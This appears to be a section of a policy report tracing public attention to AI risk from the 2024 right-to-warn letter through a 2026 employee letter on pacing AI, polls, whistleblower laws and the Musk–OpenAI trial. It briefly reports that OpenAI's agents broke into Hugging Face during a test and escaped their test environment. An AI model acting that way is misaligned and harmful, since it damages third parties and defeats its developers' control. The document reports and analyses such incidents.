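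The break-in was much closer to a focusing event than anything in 2024. It was sudden, it had a named victim, and the company responsible confirmed it. It also raised the possibility of worse harm, since a model that breaks into one company during a test might break into a hospital or a power company. People had little time to agree on what it meant. The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

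The public, however, learned of the break-in from written statements and had nothing to watch. Nobody is known to have been injured, and most newspaper readers had probably never used Hugging Face. The incident can help show whether warnings are more effective when the people giving them can cite a confirmed example, but it can't show whether people need to see harm before they worry about AI.

### The two letters compared

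*A Right to Warn* and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) both came from people who worked on advanced AI, but the two documents had little else in common. The 2026 signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that progress.

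The open letter from AI staff asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 a day later (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

| | Right-to-warn letter, 4 June 2024 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 13, of whom 8 had left their companies | 1,134 at launch, all described as employees |
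| Anonymity | 6 of the 13 were anonymous | The website lists signatories by name |
| Seniority | No executives | Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI |
| Request | Companies should let staff raise concerns about risk | The US government should help develop ways to pace AI |
| Company response | OpenAI defended its record; Google declined to comment | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed; Meta declined to comment |
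| Preceding incident | None involving an AI system | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Duration of coverage | Mostly days, with a return in September | Pacing was still under debate in December |
| Official reaction | Letters from members of Congress, then a Senate hearing | A Senate inquiry into the break-in; the president opposed slowing down |

Nobody seems to have counted articles about either letter, so the entries on duration rest on the dates of individual stories.

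Some of the people involved in the events of 2024 signed the 2026 letter. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, signed as an Anthropic employee, and John Schulman signed after moving to the AI company Thinking Machines. Joshua Achiam had criticised the right-to-warn letter for letting staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. He signed the 2026 letter, but commented that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

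People with such different views could sign the 2026 letter because its request was mild. Mowshowitz, who called it the most important open letter in years, pointed out that the signatories asked only for preparations and did not spell out the existential threat. The 13 people who signed the 2024 letter had explicitly named human extinction, so if the 2026 letter did more to keep AI risk in the news, stronger language was not the reason.

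*Pacing the Frontier* also doesn't mention Hugging Face. It focuses on automated AI research, which would have been just as relevant without the break-in. Collecting more than a thousand names at rival companies probably took longer than the week after OpenAI's disclosure, so the organisers may well have begun before anyone outside OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Reporters made the connection, and Gold described the break-in in the fourth paragraph of her story. A reporter in June 2024 would have had to use the board crisis or the exit agreements there instead.

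### Whether attention lasted

Attention lasted at least until December, although the letter was only one reason. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman publicly agreed with him. Three days later, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, headlined a meeting on AI in Washington. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported the meeting and Senator Chris Van Hollen's call for mandatory safeguards and testing.

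Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, also resigned in early September and warned that AI could kill everyone, a departure comparable to Leike's. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, writes that "a viral resignation" was followed by long Twitter threads attacking former employees who warned about AI, and by claims that donors were paying for a campaign to mislead the public. Johnston, who sympathises with the warnings, argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks, and that some politicians and the White House had been persuaded. He concedes that well-funded groups were also promoting fears about AI.

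Even with a confirmed incident two months earlier, the next resignation did not keep attention on the danger. In September 2026 critics turned to the motives of the people describing it, much as journalists had turned from Leike's warning to Altman's character in May 2024. But other developments kept the 2026 debate going. In late November, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* was still covering the debate over pacing and senators' calls for action, and in early December his *AI #197* reported that Amodei had published a second essay with proposals for legislation. A weekly AI newsletter would have found something to report in any case, so this coverage is better evidence that politicians and companies were still arguing than that the public was still listening.

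At more than four months, this was a sustained wave. It began without a bill or a deadline, which SB 1047 had in 2024.

### Polls taken after July

Several pollsters asked about AI within a few weeks of one another in the autumn:

- Politico surveyed 2,064 people from 13 to 15 September. The Russian news agency Interfax, in *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, gives the full results. On whether AI might one day destroy humanity, 17% were almost certain that it would, 20% saw a serious risk and 26% a moderate one.
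- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) presents a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely.
- YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.
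- Quinnipiac University reported on 30 September that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
- Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* carried an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

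Differences in the questions could explain most of the gap between these figures and YouGov's December 2024 poll, in which 36% said they were concerned about extinction. Politico's headline figure of 63% falls to 37% without the people who saw a "moderate" risk. Pollsters also tend to ask about whatever is in the news, and the September polls followed Amodei's essay and Coxon's resignation more closely than they followed the break-in.

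The best available comparison is the extinction question that YouGov has repeated since 2023. By September, concern had risen 19 points among liberals and barely changed among conservatives. About a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal, so that rise alone would lift the national figure by about five points. But the rise is measured from 2023, so some of it may have come before July 2026, or even before the 2024 election.

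The polls show no jump in concern about the speed of AI development. YouGov (2026) found on 9–11 May, two months before the break-in, that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. That is higher than the 64% in October, but the two polls used different methods, so the difference is not good evidence of a fall. The May result does suggest that most people who thought AI was moving too fast already held that view before any agent attacked Hugging Face.

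The parties may have moved apart. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said "too fast"; in October, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans did. Between those months, President Trump argued that slowing down would help China, which may have persuaded some Republicans. But the other polls don't show the same split. Politico found 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans worried to some degree, a gap no wider than the one in May, and CBS News said that views did not closely follow partisanship.

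YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in September after a week of warnings about AI. American party politics can't fully explain a rise in Britain.

### What voters did in November

In Jain's survey, taken about six weeks before the break-in, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. After the midterm elections in November, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* cited a poll in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The two figures aren't comparable, because voters in the later poll could name as many major factors as they liked. More of them named the cost of living, corruption, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran than named AI and data centres.

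The question also combined AI with data centres, which were unpopular for separate reasons such as noise, water use and electricity bills. Voters backed restrictions or rejected new building in 44 of the 45 local and state ballots on data centres with complete counts. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction and had reason to claim the elections as a victory for its cause, wrote that it was hard to tell how much the risks of AI itself had affected people's decisions.

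### How much the incident explains

Concern can rise without an incident of this kind, as it did in spring 2023 and again in the first half of 2025, when YouGov recorded the six-point rise in worry about extinction more than a year before the break-in. Other measures also rose before the break-in. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Gallup (2026) asked a similar question and found a rise from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, which only returned the figure to about its 2023 level of 40%.

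The lack of an incident therefore can't fully explain why the 2024 warnings didn't revive public concern. It may have contributed, but too many other things had changed by 2026 to say how much. More people were using AI, and people were more worried about work. In June 2026, 71% told the Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. AI systems were also far more capable, so a warning that they might soon do AI research by themselves was easier to believe. Safety groups had also become better at reaching the public. In April, the Inquirer described them training and paying online video makers, and one group, ControlAI, got 1.6 million views from a single sponsored video. Birkland would have expected such preparation to matter.

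The number of signatories alone probably mattered less. The employees who supported SB 1047 in September 2024 outnumbered the right-to-warn signatories by about nine to one, but their statement did not revive public concern either.

Support from company leaders fits the pattern of public attention better than a visible incident does, though three cases are too few to settle the matter. Leaders joined the warnings in 2023 and 2026, when attention lasted, but not in 2024, when it faded. An incident preceded the warnings only in 2026. A chief executive who says his own industry may have to slow down is also more newsworthy than a former employee who says so.

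The two causes may not be separate. On the day the letter came out, Altman said on a podcast that society might need time to "harden around these new capability levels", and connected this to the models that had escaped from their test. Two years earlier, OpenAI had answered its former employees by saying it was proud of its safety record. The break-in may have affected public debate mainly by making it harder for OpenAI to give that answer.

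## What the 2024 events changed later

Laws, court cases and contracts move more slowly than the news, so the events of 2024 may have had much of their effect after reporters lost interest. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some AI whistleblowers, senators proposed a federal one, and former OpenAI employees tried to block the company's restructuring. The timing alone doesn't prove that the events of 2024 caused any of this. Below, a link is documented if somebody involved, or a record from the time, cites a 2024 event as a reason or as evidence. It is plausible if the same people or proposals reappear without such a record, and sequential if only the order of dates connects the two.

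### California's second attempt

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, just over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The March draft (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB53*, 2025) dealt only with a public computing cluster and whistleblowers. Lawmakers later added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and passed the bill by 29 votes to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2025).

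The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The whistleblower rules apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the computing threshold from SB 1047. These companies may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic risk to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, and may not use a contract to prevent the report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial, but the company need not have broken any law.

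A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

"Covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition could cover a large share of the staff, including anyone who works on information security, or only a few people on a safety team. The law doesn't cover contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities. The definition doesn't mention former employees, although they made up most of the right-to-warn signatories.

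Other employees have narrower protection. An older California law lets any employee report a violation of SB 53 itself to the authorities. SB 53 requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid misleading the public about it. A company that skips tests it promised in its framework may therefore be breaking the law, and any employee can tell the Attorney General. Jacob Hilton had pointed out that in 2024 OpenAI's testers could complain only to the company.

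The same large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that, as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be large enough to have these duties.

SB 53 has a documented link to Newsom's veto of SB 1047. When he vetoed the bill, he asked a group of experts to advise the state, and SB 53's opening findings cite their report. The findings do not mention the right-to-warn letter. In *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, Booth (2025) wrote for TIME that the law's whistleblower protections responded to concerns raised by employees at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An Assembly committee had also quoted the letter at length in its analysis of SB 1047. This makes the letter's influence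 plausible, but SB 1047 already had a whistleblower section that Wiener could reuse.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite of the bill and that, before she signed it, legislators won back some of what she had removed. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it closely follows California's law.

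Sources disagree about whether the act protects whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that an amendment removed the protections in the bill as introduced, but AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) lists employee protections in the amended law. MultiState's account is more specific, and an omission would matter less in New York than in California. The Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's general whistleblower law already protects contractors and covers serious dangers to public health or safety, even if only one person is at risk.

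SB 53's influence on the RAISE Act is documented, but the act's only connection to the resignations and the right-to-warn letter is that it came after them. If legislators did drop its whistleblower section, the act is also a poor example of the letter's influence.

### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, a year after the first resignations. Its co-sponsors were Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley and Brian Schatz. Grassley and Schatz had written to OpenAI in the summer of 2024, and Hawley had questioned William Saunders and Helen Toner that September.

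In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), the sponsors argued that AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged current and former employees from going to the federal government. That argument probably also depended on the events of May 2024, because such agreements were secret until Kelsey Piper published OpenAI's. Of the laws and bills discussed here, this bill has the best-documented link to the former employees' complaints.

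The bill would protect current and former workers who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of law, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could go to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to *S. 1792* (2026) on the bill-tracking site Legisletter. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department did not act, sue in federal court. According to Congress.wiki, the remedies are reinstatement and double back pay, and a company could not make employees sign these rights away.

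None of this is law. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups urging the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it. In June 2026, Legisletter showed no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and sent to that committee. The law firm Steptoe's tracker of selected AI bills (2026), updated on 3 August, listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent.

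### Europe and the letter's four requests

The European Union's protections are broader in some ways, but the 2024 events did not produce them. Its Whistleblower Directive dates from 2019. The AI Act extends that directive to people who report violations of the act. The European Parliament approved the act in March 2024, two months before Sutskever and Leike resigned.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
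|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff who deal with critical safety risks; other employees for violations only | Catastrophic risks and violations of the act | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers who can act |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law and serious dangers to public health or safety | The employer or a public body |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Current and former AI workers | Security vulnerabilities, violations of law, neglected dangers | Congress, the Justice Department, the employer |
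| EU directive with the AI Act | Employees, former employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation | Violations of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer, authorities and, in limited cases, the public |

SB 53 comes closest to meeting the 2024 signatories' request for an anonymous channel, though they also wanted the channel to include an independent expert organisation. The law meets only part of their request for an end to gag clauses. A company may not stop a covered employee from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but SB 53 does not generally forbid agreements that ban employees from criticising the company in a newspaper.

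California lawmakers did not grant the signatories' other two requests, for freedom to warn the public and protection for people who publish confidential information after other channels fail. The EU directive does protect some public disclosures, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But it covers violations of EU law, so it may do little for a researcher in San Francisco who fears a model is dangerous when no law has been broken.

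### Kokotajlo and AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, though he presumably kept his equity after the company backed down in May 2024. He then founded a small research group, the AI Futures Project, and on 3 April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*.

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research until it can no longer be sure what goals its systems have. A whistleblower leaks an internal memo about the danger to the *New York Times*, and officials and the company must then decide whether to slow down. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills almost everyone.

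The scenario *AI 2027* reached people whom the right-to-warn letter probably had not. Kevin Roose, who had broken the story of the letter, wrote about the scenario in the *New York Times* on the day it came out. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. His remark is good evidence that the scenario reached Washington, though Vance did not adopt its recommendations.

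The 2024 dispute plausibly helped Kokotajlo find this audience. Reporters already knew him, and his sacrifice gave them a reason to believe he was sincere. But he might well have written the new forecast without the dispute, since he had published a similar one, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. Publication also didn't depend on his refusal to sign, because by April 2025 OpenAI had released most of those who did sign from their promise not to criticise it.

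*AI 2027* appeared between YouGov's March and June 2025 polls, which recorded a rise in concern about extinction. Only the timing connects the scenario to that rise. YouGov did not ask respondents whether they had heard of the scenario, and most Americans probably had not.

### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

Other former employees focused on OpenAI's legal structure. The company planned to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public benefit against its shareholders' interests. Its non-profit parent would own shares in the new corporation but no longer control it. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who by then ran a rival, was suing to stop the change.

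On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court for permission to file a brief supporting Musk's argument. Lawrence Lessig, who had represented the right-to-warn group, filed it. The twelve included Kokotajlo, Hilton, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, four of the five former OpenAI employees who had signed the 2024 letter by name. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that another of the twelve, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a declaration. Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known about the exit agreements, and concluded that he was probably lying about other things too, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter.

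Eleven months later, Markov cited the exposure of the exit agreements as evidence in a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, and he told Goldman that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because she found that it made factual claims and did not help her decide the legal questions.

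The former employees had more success with state officials, or at least better timing. On 23 April more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, published an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who both had to approve OpenAI's restructuring, to stop it. Five of the nine had also joined the court brief, and the other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*).

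The letter Not for Private Gain (2025) based its main argument on charity law, under which OpenAI's directors owed a duty to the public that the attorneys general could enforce. It argued that if a public benefit corporation took control of the technology, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and most of them would want more profit. The signatories also pointed out that Altman had told Congress in 2023 that non-profit control kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

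On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. In a follow-up, Not for Private Gain (2025) said this might be "a step in the right direction" and asked for details. OpenAI attributed its decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. A coalition of California non-profits, foundations and labour groups had asked the state to intervene two weeks before the former employees did, and Musk's lawsuit was still in progress. The former employees may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI would have been under heavy pressure anyway. A connection between the 2024 departures and the concession is plausible, mainly because some of the same people were involved.

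### The 2024 departures in court

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and his lawyers called Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve who had signed the rejected brief. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until the company disbanded it in 2024. She told the jury that OpenAI had become more focused on products and less on research, and that it would be difficult to achieve its mission without the work its disbanded safety teams had done. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she said the Superalignment team also ended in late 2024, but OpenAI had dissolved it in May.

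The court also heard videotaped testimony that day from Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who had fired Altman in 2023. She said the board had doubted whether it could trust what he told it. According to Piedmont Exedra, the line for courtroom seats that morning was the shortest since the trial began.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had neglected safety. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict. Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying that there was substantial evidence for the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the claims "on the spot". The Decoder (2026) noted that the jurors had answered only questions about the time limits. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explained that the answers depended on whether Musk's alleged injuries came before dates in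 2021 and 2022, so evidence about safety teams dissolved in 2024 could hardly have helped him.

The 2024 departures were used as evidence, but they had no visible effect on the result. Musk announced an appeal, and Bloomberg Law described the main claims as still untested. The appeal that International Business Times Australia reported that summer was in a separate trade-secrets case brought by his company xAI.

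### What the companies changed

OpenAI made its clearest change in May 2024, when it dropped the lifelong ban on criticism. In October 2024 it published its policy on how employees can raise concerns. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 found that OpenAI was the only one of seven AI companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so only after the press exposed the non-disparagement clauses in its exit agreements.

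The scandal also led people to ask about other companies' contracts. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged on LessWrong that some departing employees had signed non-disparagement agreements. He wrote that they were free to disclose this, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. Three months later, Anthropic added to its safety policy a promise not to use such clauses to discourage people from raising these concerns in public.

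Nobody outside the companies appears to have checked whether they keep these promises. Outsiders can read the policies, but to find out what happens to people who use them, they would need access to severance agreements, complaints and personnel decisions. Coons's office still described restrictive agreements as a current problem when it announced the federal bill in June 2025. The Judiciary Committee later referred more cautiously to their "alleged use", and neither statement identified a company or an agreement. The researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Their case gives reason to doubt the promises, but OpenAI disputed their account.

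### Whether the changes would have come anyway

Arguably, most of this would have happened without the 2024 warnings. Europe had already legislated, Wiener was working on AI safety before anyone resigned, and Grassley had championed whistleblowers for decades. This argument is strong for the general idea of protecting AI employees but weaker for gag clauses, because OpenAI had kept its agreements secret and changed them within days of their exposure.

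The sceptic can also argue that the new protections are too weak to matter. The Institute for Law & AI called the $10,000 maximum fine for retaliation "meagre", since it applies to companies with revenue in the hundreds of millions or more, though an employee could also sue for damages. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve breaking the law, which was what most worried the 2024 signatories. Sophie Luskin argued in Tech Policy Press that the law fell short on protecting whistleblowers, but welcomed its secure reporting channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights (Luskin, 2025).

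SB 53 gives California employees a legal protection they did not have when the thirteen signed the right-to-warn letter. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must produce annual anonymized reports on what covered employees have disclosed, which should make it clearer whether they are using that protection.
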